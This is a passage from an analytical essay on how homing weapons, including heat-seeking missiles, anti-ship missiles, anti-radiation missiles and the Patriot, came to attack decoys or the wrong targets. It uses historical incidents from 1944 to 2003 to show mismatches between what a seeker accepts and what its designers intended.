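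They considered hiding the ship's heat or jamming the seeker, but thought neither was enough. The bomber's crew would already have aimed the bomb at the ship, and the seeker made only small corrections, so a bomb with a blinded seeker might still land close enough to do damage. A decoy would use the seeker's corrections to steer the bomb away from the ship. *Nonelectronic Countermeasures for Infrared Guided Missiles, Part III* (1950), by the same three researchers, described this as offering the bomb "a more attractive target". White used nearly the same phrase about flares in 2012.

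Measurements from 1944 had shown that piers and land could act as accidental decoys, because they often gave a stronger signal than a nearby ship. Saunders and colleagues judged ships in small harbours and narrow rivers to be "practically invulnerable" to heat-homing missiles. In their report's table of average signals, the strongest ship, a freighter, measured 2.06 on the instrument's scale, while a fire at a rubbish dump measured more than 7.75.

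They considered the name "heat-homing" somewhat misleading because the Dove responded to any difference in infrared between an object and its background. It could home on a cold object in warm surroundings just as well as on a hot one. A reflecting film on the sea could therefore serve as a decoy, since it would reflect the sky and look cold from above. It would work much less well under heavy cloud, which gives off more infrared than a clear sky. The designers wanted the Dove to attack ships, and people described it as homing on heat, but its S was thermal contrast.

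The report also notes that a seeker's response to the same two objects can change as the bomb falls. From high up, the Dove might not separate a ship from a large, warm rock beside it, and would steer towards a point between them. Closer in, the rock could fill so much of the view that it became the background, and the bomb might then turn towards the ship, perhaps too late to hit it. An object can therefore enter or leave S while the weapon is falling.

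Saunders and colleagues wrote that any missile able to home on a given target would follow a decoy that was slightly smaller, gave a somewhat stronger signal and came within the missile's view. The decoy's designers would not need to know how the missile worked. This is right for a seeker that measures only size and signal strength. Such a seeker has to accept the ship as a target, and if it always follows the stronger signal, it will follow a stronger copy of the ship's signal. The claim fails once a seeker measures something else, such as temperature, because it can then reject a hotter decoy as too hot.

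The first infrared flares at China Lake were meant to draw missiles towards aircraft rather than away from them. Early Sidewinder tests used Hellcats, old propeller fighters converted into drones, which gave off too little heat for the missile, so the station attached flares to them. According to a US Navy history quoted in Aviation Stack Exchange's *When were flares first used as IR countermeasures and by whom*, this work began in 1954 and each drone needed between six and sixteen flares. The tests could show that the missile steered well towards a hot spot, but that hot spot was a flare rather than the aircraft itself. According to the same history, the station's first flare designed as a countermeasure dates from about 1959, and B-47 and B-52 bombers carried decoy flares from around 1960.

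### New conditions and matching decoys

Once aircraft carried flares, missile designers needed a way to reject them. They began with colour, meaning how an object's radiation is spread across wavelengths. A flare has to fit into a small tube on the aircraft, so it can outshine an engine only by being far hotter. Hotter objects emit a larger share of their radiation at short wavelengths, so designers could use this difference to tell flares from engines.

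A seeker can use this difference by measuring the scene in two wavelength bands. Suppose an aircraft gives 1 unit in the short band for every 2 in the long band, a ratio of 0.5, and a flare gives 3 units in the short band for every 1 in the long band, a ratio of 3. A rule that rejects any source with a ratio above 1.5 will exclude the flare however bright it is. (The numbers are again invented.)

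The other side can respond with a cooler decoy whose ratio is closer to the aircraft's. White says such decoys are usually less intense, but can protect aircraft that give off less heat and can supplement hot flares. The Navy history quoted on Aviation Stack Exchange describes a proposal from about 1957 for an inflatable decoy, heated from inside to roughly the temperature of a jet engine's hot surfaces. Its spectrum would have been closer to the aircraft's than a bare flare's was.

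A seeker can also detect sudden jumps in brightness, because a flare must brighten quickly, while it is still close to the aircraft. White does not think such a jump is enough to identify a flare, but it can trigger other checks. An aircraft that lights its afterburner also brightens suddenly, so a rule based only on sudden brightening would probably reject some real targets. Decoy designers responded with flares that brightened more slowly, but these were not dependable, because the seeker might have other rules.

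The designers also added a condition based on movement. An ordinary flare slows sharply and falls, while the aircraft flies on. A seeker that tracks its target's path can reject a source that leaves that path too abruptly. In response, decoy designers can try to make decoys that stay with the aircraft longer.

Later seekers also measured shape. They swept a narrow view across the scene to build up a rough picture, or used an array of detectors like the one in a digital camera. A small flare may be as bright as an aircraft, but it looks different in a detailed picture. Aircraft can release several different decoys together or in sequence to make that picture harder to interpret. White argues that the more varied the decoys, the more likely one of them, or some combination, will draw the missile away.

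Variety also helps because neither side knows exactly what it will meet. When White was writing, no system in service could tell an aircraft which type of heat-seeking missile was approaching, so the crew could not choose the best decoy for it. The geometry also keeps changing, and in White's example, a decoy that fails when the missile is 10,000 feet away might save the aircraft at 2,000 feet.

White concludes that people can eventually counter every missile and defeat every countermeasure, and that the time and cost of doing so are what matter. White is an experienced engineer but gives no figures for this judgement in the unclassified text. The war in Afghanistan fits it, however. The Mujahedeen, who were fighting the Soviet army, first had Soviet SA-7b missiles, which flares could easily defeat. In 1986 the United States began supplying them with Stinger missiles. White attributes heavy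 Soviet aircraft losses to the Stinger, and says that the Soviet Union then sped up its work on flares and fitted more dispensers to its aircraft.

### The missile that ignored American flares

A flare dispenser from that war unpleasantly surprised the US Air Force. John Manclark, who commanded the 4477th Test and Evaluation Squadron from 1985 to 1987, described one of the squadron's tests to the aviation journalist Bill Sweetman in 2012. The squadron flew Soviet aircraft. The National Interest's *Why America's Mighty Military Doesn't Always Dominate the Battlefield* (2017) reprints his account.

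According to Manclark, the CIA gave the squadron a flare dispenser from a Soviet Su-25 that had been shot down in Afghanistan, and the mechanics got it working on a MiG-21. In 1987 the squadron used it to test the AIM-9P, a version of the Sidewinder with a rule for rejecting flares. The missile rejected American flares and flew toward the aircraft, but it followed the Soviet flares.

Manclark said, "We had designed it to reject American flares." The Soviet ones differed in burn time, intensity and how they separated from the aircraft. He said they were also dirty and "none of them looked the same". The engineers had wanted to exclude flares in general, but they wrote a rule that worked for the American flares they had.

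An invented example shows how such a rule could pass its tests. Suppose every American flare moves away from the aircraft at between 8 and 10 units of speed, and engineers program the seeker to reject any hot source that separates faster than 7. In tests with 10 American flares, the seeker rejects all 10. Suppose also that Soviet flares separate at speeds from 3 to 12, with 4 in every 10 slower than 7. The seeker will accept those 4 and follow them because they are brighter than the aircraft.

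The aircraft needs only one of its flares to get past the rule. If it drops four, and each has a 40 per cent chance of acceptance, the chance that the seeker accepts at least one is 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87 per cent. Uneven manufacturing, which would normally count as a defect, makes the flares more effective in this example. (In machine learning, a rule that fits its examples too closely is said to be overfitted.)

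The engineers could instead have based the rule on the aircraft, rejecting anything that moved or brightened in a way no aircraft could. That would exclude even unfamiliar flares, as long as they behaved differently from aircraft. But it would require good measurements of how enemy aircraft looked in many conditions, and too strict a rule would reject some real aircraft. A rule based on known flares is easier to test because the engineers can use flares from their own stores.

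The AIM-9P story rests on one participant's recollection 25 years later. No test report, count of shots or second witness seems to be public, and the retellings repeat the same interview. Manclark commanded the squadron, so he was well placed to know what happened, but he may have simplified it. His account is technically plausible. White offers no evidence that the event happened, but confirms that missiles can reject flares by their spectrum and timing, and that decoys with different characteristics can get past such rules.

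Manclark also said that the same thing had happened with other weapons, which he could not discuss because they were still in service. He said simulators of Soviet surface-to-air missiles had also turned out to differ from the real ones every time the Americans obtained one. If he was right, the problem went well beyond a single missile, and the value of general praise for flare resistance depends on whose countermeasures the testers used. This applies, for example, to Young's description of the AIM-9L, which entered production in 1976, as hard to distract even with countermeasures made for the purpose.

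Testing a countermeasure against only one type of missile can also make it look more effective than it is. White describes trials in the early 1970s of an infrared jammer, a device that stays on the aircraft and emits pulses to disrupt the timing a seeker uses to find its target. A drone with a jammer made 17 American Redeye missiles miss. The testers switched the jammer off for the 18th shot, and the missile hit. The wide misses came from an overloaded stage in the electronics that only the Redeye had. The Redeye also worked at a shorter wavelength, where a jammer could more easily overpower the aircraft's signal. Later missiles of a similar type missed less often and by smaller distances.

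### The miss over Syria

In June 2017 a US Navy F/A-18E fired a Sidewinder at a Syrian Su-22, a strike aircraft of 1970s design, from about half a mile away. The missile missed, and the pilot then shot the Su-22 down with a radar-guided AIM-120. The National Interest reports that Soviet-built flares had decoyed the Sidewinder, which was probably an AIM-9X, the newest version. The AIM-9X has an imaging seeker and was designed to resist decoys.

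This explanation is disputed. The Pentagon had released no details when the article appeared, and the article does not identify with certainty which version of the missile the pilot fired. A flare, a missile fault or a shot from too close could have caused the miss, and half a mile is very short range even for a Sidewinder. The National Interest speculates that the AIM-9X might be one of the weapons Manclark could not talk about, but he was describing tests in the 1980s, long before the AIM-9X, and an imaging seeker would probably have different rules for rejecting flares. The miss over Syria therefore should not count as a second case of the AIM-9P problem.

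### Tests and combat in Vietnam

American missiles had also done well in tests before performing poorly in Vietnam, but the explanation may not be the same. The table gives hit rates for the Sidewinder and for the AIM-7 Sparrow, a larger missile that homed on radar reflections. The Sidewinder's early rate comes from Young, and the other figures come from The National Interest. Rolling Thunder was the American bombing campaign of 1965 to 1968, and the two Linebacker campaigns followed in 1972.

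| Setting | AIM-7 Sparrow | AIM-9 Sidewinder |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 80 to 90% | About 60%, including early combat |
| Operational tests | 50 to 60% | No separate figure |
| Rolling Thunder | 8% (27 of 340) | 16% (29 of 187) |
| Linebacker I and II | 11% | 19% |
| Gulf War, 1991 | 51% | 67% |

Young puts the Sidewinder's rate at the end of Rolling Thunder slightly lower, at roughly 10 to 15 per cent. Either figure is at most about a quarter of the rate that tests and early combat had suggested.

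In September 1958, Nationalist Chinese pilots used Sidewinders to shoot down at least four Communist Chinese MiG-17s over the Taiwan Strait. Young argues that this success hid the missile's weaknesses. The MiG pilots did not know that the weapon existed. The fighting was at high altitude, where a hot engine stands out well against cold air, and by chance nobody fired towards the sun or at a target in front of clouds. The missile's target definition worked well in these conditions, and the war ended before the other side could respond.

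In Vietnam nearly all of this changed. The North Vietnamese knew the Sidewinder's specifications from Soviet espionage, and their pilots turned sharply when they saw a launch. Surface-to-air missiles forced American aircraft to fly lower, where the air was warmer and there were more heat sources on the ground. American crews often fired from ranges or angles at which the missile could not work. Ground crews, who had to keep up a high rate of missions, damaged missiles through rough handling.

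Only some of these causes concern what the seeker accepted. The hot ground does, because it put objects in S that were not in T. A MiG could turn too sharply for the missile to follow, even though the seeker had accepted the right aircraft. A launch from the wrong position was a failure of the gate, which here was part of the crew's training. A damaged missile might fail whatever its target definition.

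None of these histories breaks down the misses by cause, but an example with invented numbers shows why a breakdown matters. Suppose that crews fire half of their missiles from a suitable position, 60 per cent of the missiles work, 80 per cent of the seekers stay on the MiG instead of the ground or the sun, and 70 per cent of the remaining missiles hit. The overall hit rate is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 17 per cent. A perfect target definition that kept every seeker on the MiG would raise it only to 21 per cent. Training crews to fire 90 per cent of their missiles from a suitable position would raise it to 30 per cent.

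The results of the two American services in 1972 suggest that training and reliability did matter a great deal. The Air Force introduced an improved Sidewinder, the AIM-9J, but many of its crews had little training in air combat, and Young says the Air Force struggled to get above 10 per cent. The Navy had founded its Top Gun school and had a more reliable version, the AIM-9H. Its crews did much better, although they did not reach the 60 per cent of 1958. Because the Navy had changed both the missile and the training, we cannot tell how much each contributed.

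In *FLASHBACK*, a short account, the Air Force historian Duddy (2025) is less positive about the wartime changes. Duddy writes that missiles were unreliable throughout the war and that modest design improvements did little for the results. The combined figures fit this, since the Sidewinder's rate rose by only three percentage points between the two periods. But if the Air Force fired many of the missiles, those figures could also hide a real improvement in the Navy's rate.

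Comparison with the Sparrow helps test whether the heat-seeker's target definition explains its misses. The Sparrow did not home on heat, so the sun and hot ground could not draw it away in the same way, and the launching aircraft's radar largely determined its target. Yet its hit rate in Rolling Thunder was only half that of the Sidewinder.

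## Anti-ship missiles that took any large radar echo

An aircraft that fired a Sparrow had to keep its radar pointed at the target until the missile arrived. Anti-ship missiles such as the Soviet Styx, the French Exocet and the American Harpoon carried their own radars, so a crew could fire one from tens of miles away and leave. The seeker found its target near the end of the flight, when the crew could no longer correct a mistake.

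These missiles use active homing, which means they home on echoes of their own radar pulses rather than on an enemy's radar transmitter. The delay of an echo gives the distance to the object. A steel ship has large flat sides and many corners, so it usually returns a much stronger echo than the sea around it. The designers used echo strength as their proxy for a warship, although a grain carrier can return an equally strong echo.

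### A place, a time and a large echo

Before launch, the crew measures the target's position and passes it to the missile, which flies towards that position using its own motion sensors. According to rough figures in Brooks (2022), *Was the "Atlantic conveyor" sacrificed to save the British from defeat?*, the Exocets that Argentina fired at British ships in 1982 flew at about 10 miles a minute, 10 to 15 metres above the sea, and their radars would have switched on about five miles from the target's expected position. Once switched on, the radar searches a set area. If it receives a strong enough echo from there, it locks on and the missile homes on the source.

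The target definition, S, therefore covered any large echo that came from inside the search area while the radar was on. None of these conditions identified a ship as an enemy. The crew specified the intended ship by choosing where and when the missile searched, which was enough if it was the only large ship there.

The designers could not make the search area very small, because ships move. A ship travelling at 24 knots can move 1 nautical mile during a missile's 2.5-minute flight. If we allow another mile for measurement and navigation errors, the search area is a circle with a radius of 2 miles. A 10-minute flight needs a radius of 5 miles.

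If other ships are scattered at random with an average density of ρ per square mile, the chance that at least one is inside an area of A square miles is 1 − e^(−ρA). The table uses invented densities of one other ship per 100 square miles for a busy sea and one per 10,000 for a quiet sea.

| Flight time | Search area (square miles) | Chance of another ship, busy sea | Chance of another ship, quiet sea |
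|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 minutes | 12.6 | 12% | 0.1% |
| 10 minutes | 78.5 | 54% | 0.8% |

The seeker and its echo threshold are the same in all four cases. Engineers who tested the seeker only in the quiet sea would almost never see it attack the wrong ship.

### Styx missiles and the Israeli missile boats

In October 1967 Egyptian missile boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with Styx missiles. Israel then built a force of small, fast boats armed with its own missile, the Gabriel. The Gabriel had a range of about 11 nautical miles and the Styx about 24, so an Israeli boat had to cross 13 miles of sea under threat before it could fire, which takes about 22 minutes at 35 knots.

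Herut Tzemah, the Israeli navy's chief electronics officer, had no Styx to examine when he designed a defence against it. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Navy*, he tried to imagine what electronics a Soviet engineer would have put into the missile. He proposed a jammer that would send back pulses similar in wavelength and rate to those of the missile's radar, either drowning out the real echoes or creating false ones. He also proposed *chaff*, strips of aluminium that rockets scatter in the air. A cloud of chaff can return a radar echo as large as a ship's. Like the Foxer noisemaker, it does not have to resemble a ship in any other way.

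The Israeli navy also assumed that the Styx, which the Soviets had designed for use against large ships, could not hit boats as small as its own. *Orit*, a history by Pinko, a veteran of that navy, describes the incident that showed otherwise. On the night of 13 May 1970, Egyptian boats fired three or four Styx missiles off the Egyptian coast. Two exploded over the Orit, an Israeli fishing boat about 20 metres long, and two of its four crew died. Israeli missile boats nearby had recorded the seekers' transmissions and tracked the missiles on radar. Analysts concluded from these records that the seekers had locked on to the Orit despite its weak echo. S therefore included smaller targets than the navy had assumed, and the navy redesigned its defences.

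Investigators considered whether the missile boats' electronic defences, which were in use that night, had diverted the missiles onto the fishing boat, but they rejected this explanation. In 2020 a retired Egyptian admiral said that the Egyptian boats had seen the Orit on radar and fired because they took it for an intelligence ship. If that is right, the seekers attacked the object the Egyptian crews had chosen but misidentified. Some doubt remains, because Pinko also describes the missiles as fired towards the two missile boats, and the navy was investigating its own equipment.

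Indian crews made a similar mistake in the 1971 war with Pakistan. They fired two Styx missiles at a radar contact off Karachi. According to the United Service Institution of India's *Operation Trident*, they later learned that the contact was a merchant ship, the Venus Challenger. The Egyptian and Indian crews had used much the same target definition as the missile's seeker, a radar echo in a place where they expected an enemy.

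Mosaic's *How Israel Spirited Five Boats Out of France and Transformed Naval Warfare* (2020) notes that the Israelis could test their defence against the Styx only in combat. That test came in October 1973, on the first night of the Yom Kippur War, when Israeli and Syrian missile boats met off the Syrian port of Latakia. The Syrians fired first. According to the Jewish Virtual Library, their missiles flew overhead or dived into the water. Some accounts say the Syrians had fired at a formation of chaff clouds and helicopters, which would mean that the decoys deceived the crews before any missile's seeker.

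Syrian and Egyptian boats fired more than 50 Styx missiles during the war, and Pinko writes that none hit its intended target. This is better evidence than the U-boat crews' claims about the T5, because a navy knows which of its boats returned. If each missile had an independent 6 per cent chance of hitting, all 50 would miss less than one time in 20, so the true chance was probably below 6 per cent.

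The boats' small size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because at least half of the missiles fired on the night of the Orit's loss reached a small boat with no countermeasures. But the Orit was only one case, and it was a fishing boat, much slower than a missile boat. The totals also do not show how much of the protection came from jamming and how much from chaff.

### Two Exocets fired at a carrier

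The Israeli missile boats carried their own defences, but in the Falklands War of 1982 the British ship Atlantic Conveyor sailed without chaff among warships that had it. The ship was a 695-foot container ship carrying helicopters and stores for the force sent to retake the islands from Argentina. Brooks, who served aboard as an officer, says there was no time to fit chaff launchers during the ship's conversion. Inner Temple Library's *Legal fears left Atlantic Conveyor defenceless* (2007), quoting The Times, gives another reason: government lawyers feared that it was illegal to fit weapon systems to a merchant ship.

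On 25 May two Argentine Super Étendard jets, each carrying an Exocet, approached the British carriers Hermes and Invincible from the north-west. The pilots flew low with their radars off, then made two brief climbs to search. On the second climb they detected a small ship with two large ones behind it. They selected the largest, fired, and turned for home.

Brooks used ships' logs, the board of inquiry's report and witnesses' memories to identify those three echoes. The small ship was probably the frigate Ambuscade, and the large ones Hermes and the Atlantic Conveyor. The two large ships were on the same heading and Hermes was the bulkier, so the pilots probably chose Hermes. A report sent from the carrier about an hour after the attack supports this. The summary in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Falklands* describes two Exocets fired at Hermes, with the Atlantic Conveyor hit instead.

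The identification of the pilots' target is still an inference. Ambuscade and Hermes lay along the same line from the aircraft, and both captains thought their own ship was the target. Admiral Woodward, who commanded the carrier group, wrote that the pilots had probably fired at Ambuscade.

The British had two or three minutes to respond. Ambuscade fired three rounds of chaff to one side of the missiles' path, to create other large echoes before the missiles locked on. Hermes also fired chaff, to draw away any missile that had already locked on to the carrier. The frigate Alacrity fired chaff too, according to the British defence blog Think Defence.

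Witnesses could see only the missiles' movements, so any account of what the seekers did next is a reconstruction. Brooks thinks the seekers probably locked briefly on to a chaff cloud, lost it and searched again. From Ambuscade, the missiles seemed to turn left before passing through the chaff behind the ship. A diarist on another frigate, quoted by Think Defence, wrote that the chaff "worked for a second but the missiles locked on again". Operators in Hermes, however, thought from a change in the signal that the missiles had locked on to the carrier. A lookout in Hermes saw a missile come towards the carrier, then bear right and hit the Atlantic Conveyor. These observations fit a late change of target, but they do not show which cloud drew the missiles or whether either seeker ever locked on to Hermes.

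The board of inquiry found that two Exocets had struck the ship's port quarter, the left side near the stern, though some public accounts mention only one hit. Twelve people died, including the captain, and the ship sank under tow three days later. The official despatch in The Gazette mentions the countermeasures and the hit in the same sentence, with no suggestion that one led to the other.

Others did make that connection. *Falklands War 1982 Photoss*, a page on Ambuscade's website, says that the frigate's chaff "may have diverted the missile away from us and towards her". A Ministry of Defence paper sent to the prime minister a week after the attack gave much the same sequence but, according to Brooks, judged the warships' defence faultless.

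In a trial with one ship and one missile, this would also have counted as a success. But a missile can fly through a chaff cloud undamaged, and if its seeker can search again, it may find a neighbouring ship. Suppose a missile would certainly hit a ship without chaff, chaff draws away 80 per cent of missiles, and half of those hit another ship. The first ship's risk falls from 100 to 20 per cent, but the chance that the missile hits some ship in the group falls only to 60 per cent. Woodward seems to have seen this, since he wrote in his war diary that using merchant ships as spare targets was probably not a good idea unless they also had chaff.

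Whether this was a wrong-target engagement depends on whose intended class, T, we use. The pilots wanted to hit a carrier, but the missiles hit a container ship. The missile's designers, however, wanted it to attack large enemy ships, and the Atlantic Conveyor was serving as one. The commander of the British land forces called its destruction the most serious loss of the war.

### The order to turn

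Analysts had advised the British ships to turn end-on to approaching Exocets, because a ship usually returns a weaker echo from its narrow end. The missiles were coming from a bearing of 310°, so the carriers turned their bows that way. The Atlantic Conveyor had cluster bombs stored near its bow, and it was meant to show its stern instead, on a heading of 130°. At 1940 GMT, Hermes ordered it to turn to port onto 040°, at right angles to the missiles' path. Woodward wrote in his book that the captain turned on his own initiative, but the board of inquiry recorded the order, and an officer in Ambuscade heard it over the radio.

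We can get a rough idea of what this did by treating the ship as a rectangle 695 feet long and 92 feet wide. If its heading is *a* degrees away from stern-on, the width facing the missiles is:

width = 695 sin *a* + 92 cos *a*

| Heading | Angle from stern-on | Width facing a missile from 310° |
|---|---|---|
| 170°, before the order | 40° | 517 feet |
| 130°, the agreed defence | 0° | 92 feet |
| 090°, partway through the turn | 40° | 517 feet |
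| 040°, the heading ordered | 90° | 695 feet |

A real echo also depends on flat surfaces and corners, so these widths are only a guide. They show that a port turn from 170° to 040° takes the ship past the safest heading, so it matters a good deal how far the ship had turned when the seekers searched.

Brooks infers from the smoke's drift that the ship was heading close to 040° when the missiles hit. The inquiry's evidence suggests it was at an earlier stage of its turn. Think Defence quotes the inquiry's finding that the ship was "passing through approximately 90 degrees" at the time, which may be a compass heading. Brooks also cites the inquiry's statement that the crew saw the missiles approaching from 150° to port of the bow, which is 30° from dead astern.

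*Atlantic Conveyor*, a companion website on Brooks's research, estimates that the whole turn would have taken two minutes. If the ship turned at a steady rate and was heading 090° at impact, it would have been within 8° of stern-on half a minute earlier, when the missiles were about five miles away. By the time they had passed the chaff and searched again, it would have been showing more of its side. These angles are all approximate because the missiles also changed direction. The order may therefore have enlarged the echo less than Brooks suggests, although a ship that stopped its turn at 130° would presumably have been harder to detect.

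Why Hermes gave the order is even less certain. The companion website considers whether someone meant to hide the ship among drifting chaff, move it out of the search area or use it as a spare target. Woodward said he would have countermanded the order had he known of it, and the captain of Hermes could not explain it. Brooks suspects a miscommunication. The correct heading, 130°, is a turn of 40° to port from 170°, and someone may have sent "port to 040°" instead. The main evidence for this explanation is that the arithmetic fits.

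### A freighter on a missile range

On 12 December 1988 an American F/A-18 fired a practice Harpoon missile without explosives at a target hulk off Hawaii. With no decoy present, the missile hit the Jagvivek, an Indian merchant ship bound for Singapore, and killed a crewman. The US Navy said in a statement printed in the Deseret News that the pilot had fired close enough to the ship's path for the seeker "to guide on it instead of the original target".

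The Navy said the Jagvivek was in restricted waters, about 80 miles north-west of Kauai. The Los Angeles Times' *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says* reports that the Navy had given notice of the exercise four days earlier and broadcast radio warnings when it closed the range. A spokesman said staff normally searched the area for ships before firing, and that he would find it hard to believe they had not done so that day.

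The ship's captain, P.M. Mirchandani, gave a different account. He said the missile range had told him what course to steer and later, 40 minutes before the missile hit, had told him he was clear of the area. The Navy could not confirm this and promised to investigate.

Both accounts could be partly true, since the ship may have followed its instructions and still been in restricted waters if the instructions were wrong. At 15 knots, a typical speed for a freighter, it would have covered 10 nautical miles in those 40 minutes. If it had been clear of the area and kept moving away, it should have been well outside by then. So either the instructions were wrong, the captain misunderstood or misremembered them, or the Navy was wrong about the ship's position.

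Newspapers also disagreed about the ship's length. The Deseret News gave it as 250 feet and the longer Los Angeles Times report as 550. An item in the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988), a column of short news reports, also gave 550, but another item in the paper that day gave 250. Without the size of the hulk and the seeker's rule for choosing between two echoes, the length doesn't show why the seeker selected the freighter. The freighter might have returned the larger echo, or it might have been the only ship in the area the seeker searched. At either length, it was large enough to satisfy S.

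The pilot launched the missile from beyond visual range of both ships, and by the Navy's own account the seeker guided on the freighter instead of the hulk. The seeker could do this without malfunctioning, because both ships were large objects on the sea and nothing in the echo marked either as the target. The Navy told reporters that the freighter had "diverted" the missile, which makes it sound as if the ship interfered with a weapon that already had a target.

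The same seeker would have been adequate on an empty range. The notices, radio warnings and search for shipping were meant to keep the range empty, and the exercise depended on them as much as on the missile itself. People who set tasks for AI systems can also rely on conditions in the environment that they never state. In this case the Navy had told passing ships that the range needed to be empty, but the seeker had no way to check whether it was.

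## Anti-radiation missiles and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

An *anti-radiation missile* homes on the radio waves (the "radiation" in its name) sent out by someone else's radar. Radar-guided anti-ship missiles instead home on echoes of their own pulses. Air forces fire anti-radiation missiles at the ground radars that direct anti-aircraft guns and missiles. The best-known American type is the AGM-88 HARM, or High-Speed Anti-Radiation Missile.

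The seeker is passive, so it needs a way to tell one transmission from another. Different kinds of radar transmit in different patterns, and designers use this pattern, or signature, as the proxy feature. *The Time A F-4G Wild Weasel's Anti-Radiation Missile...*, an article on the defence news site TWZ, describes a library of signatures that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies keep up to date. Aircraft that attack air defences carry a copy. The missile's target definition, S, is roughly a transmission arriving now that matches the chosen library entry.

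S therefore includes an enemy gun radar only while it transmits, although the radar belongs to the intended class, T, even when it is switched off. A radar crew can remove the signal completely by switching off, whereas an escort captain could only make a ship quieter by slowing down.

Switching off a radar makes the guns and missiles that depend on it much less dangerous. That may satisfy the aircrew who fired the missile, since they are often trying to protect other aircraft. Counting destroyed radars would leave out this benefit, just as counting decoyed torpedoes would leave out the ships that Foxer protected by discouraging U-boats from firing.

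The definition can also include transmitters that nobody wants to attack, such as a friendly or civilian radar whose signature resembles an entry in the library.

### A bomber's tail radar

This seems to have happened to an American B-52 bomber in the 1991 Gulf War. In TWZ's account, two B-52s flew low into Iraq at night, with F-4G Wild Weasels, which specialise in attacking radars, high above them. An F-4G crew detected the radar of an anti-aircraft gun battery in the bombers' path and fired a HARM at it. The missile instead homed on one B-52's tail radar, which aimed the bomber's guns at fighters coming from behind. The warhead exploded just behind the bomber and tore away part of its tail. The crew landed in Saudi Arabia, and the aircraft later returned to service.

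TWZ attributes the mistake to the library. Many gun radars had such similar signatures that analysts filed them under one general label for anti-aircraft artillery, and the bomber's tail radar was similar enough to fall under it too. The F-4G crew had apparently fired without first identifying a specific type of radar, so the general label was the missile's only description of its target.

Merging entries widens S, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose three enemy radars send 950, 1,000 and 1,080 pulses a second. Analysts cannot reliably tell them apart, so they make one entry that covers everything from 900 to 1,100. A friendly radar that sends 1,040 pulses a second is now in S. Three narrow entries, each allowing 10 pulses either way, would have excluded the friendly radar, but they would also have excluded an unrecorded fourth enemy radar at 1,030.

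The evidence for the B-52 story is not strong. TWZ cites no official report and calls the missile's firing the least clear part of the incident. Some people say the F-4G crew mistook the tail radar for an Iraqi one. Others say the missile homed on a second radar in the tail, which warned the bomber's crew of approaching missiles. In every version a friendly transmitter satisfied S, but the versions differ on whether the F-4G crew was also deceived.

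### The house in Sofia

In late April 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a HARM destroyed a house in a suburb of Sofia, the capital of neighbouring Bulgaria. Nobody was hurt. NATO's spokesman, Jamie Shea, said that a Yugoslav radar had locked on to a NATO jet, that the jet had fired the missile in self-defence, and that the missile had strayed "after the ground radar was turned off" (CBS News, *Stray Missile Hits Sofia*).

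CBS News puts the suburb about 40 miles from the Yugoslav border. The Los Angeles Times' *NATO Plane Mistakenly Hits Bulgarian Suburb* puts it 30 miles away and reports that the house was empty. At twice the speed of sound, a missile would have covered even 40 miles in only about two minutes.

A house does not emit radar pulses, so this one was probably never in S. If Shea was right, the radar left S during the flight and the missile kept flying until it came down. Another transmitter in Sofia could have drawn it there, but neither news report mentions one. The Sofia case is therefore better evidence of what happens when a target leaves S than of a wrong object entering it. It also shows that the missile had no effective gate on where it could go once its target had disappeared.

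A British minister told the House of Lords in June 1999 that six missiles had fallen in Bulgaria since the Kosovo conflict began, and that NATO had admitted five were its own (Hansard (1999)). The minister did not give their types, so we cannot tell how many were anti-radiation missiles that had lost track of a radar.

### An aircraft that fitted the description of a missile

Patriot is an American ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station for its crew. The radar's transmissions make the battery a natural target for anti-radiation missiles, which the crew have to recognise before they arrive. The designers gave the battery's computer a target definition for recognising these missiles, and this definition determined which symbol the crew saw on their screens.

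During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, a two-seat strike aircraft, and killed both of its crew. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF board of inquiry's findings. Late on 22 March, the Tornado was returning from a mission over Iraq to its base at Ali Al Salem in Kuwait. The pilot had just begun to descend and was at nearly 18,000 feet. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared that meant an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them.

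The computer classified objects by characteristics such as their flight profile and whether they replied to an identification signal. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because programmers had based them on the many such missiles available around the world. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent towards the airfield. Its crew were following the published speeds and heights for returning aircraft, but the planners who wrote those procedures had not considered where the Patriot batteries were.

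The board thought the criteria should have been "much tauter, based on the known threat from Iraq". The designers' T was every anti-radiation missile in the world, while the crew in Kuwait needed to recognise only the ones that Iraq might fire. A narrower definition might have missed a missile that Iraq had acquired in secret, but the board evidently considered that risk acceptable.

### No reply to the identification signal

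The criteria also included a rule for rejecting friendly aircraft. In Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a ground station or aircraft sends a radio query and a friendly aircraft automatically replies. The battery used an encrypted form called Mode 4. The Tornado did not reply, and the board concluded that a reply would have prevented its classification as a missile.

The board believed that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a failed power supply. Ground crew had tested Mode 4 before the engines started and found it working, and the navigator had checked the switches at the right times during the flight. But some power failures did not trigger a cockpit warning, and there is no firm evidence that the aircraft responded to any IFF interrogation during the mission. The RAF had a procedure for aircraft with a failed IFF, but the crew could not use it because they did not know theirs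 had failed.

All the coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted identification mode called Mode 1. The battery could not check it because nobody had loaded the codes, which the board counted as another contributory factor. Mode 1 might not have saved this aircraft, though, because a power failure may have disabled both modes.

An IFF reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. *Who Goes There*, a study of friendly fire by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, had made this point in 1993. It described IFF as a way to sort objects into friends and unknowns, leaving some other method to find the enemies among the unknowns. It also said that, in most circumstances, people would be reluctant to treat the lack of a reply as enough reason to fire. The Patriot battery's other method was to check the flight profile,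 but the profile it used fitted missiles from all over the world, so it did little to identify enemies among the unknowns.

### One minute to decide

The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The aircraft was in S for only a short part of its journey home. But waiting would have been dangerous if the symbol had been correct, because a missile flying at twice the speed of sound would have come more than 20 miles closer in that minute.

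The Army had also trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training focused on general types of threat rather than on false alarms or the weapons Iraq actually had.

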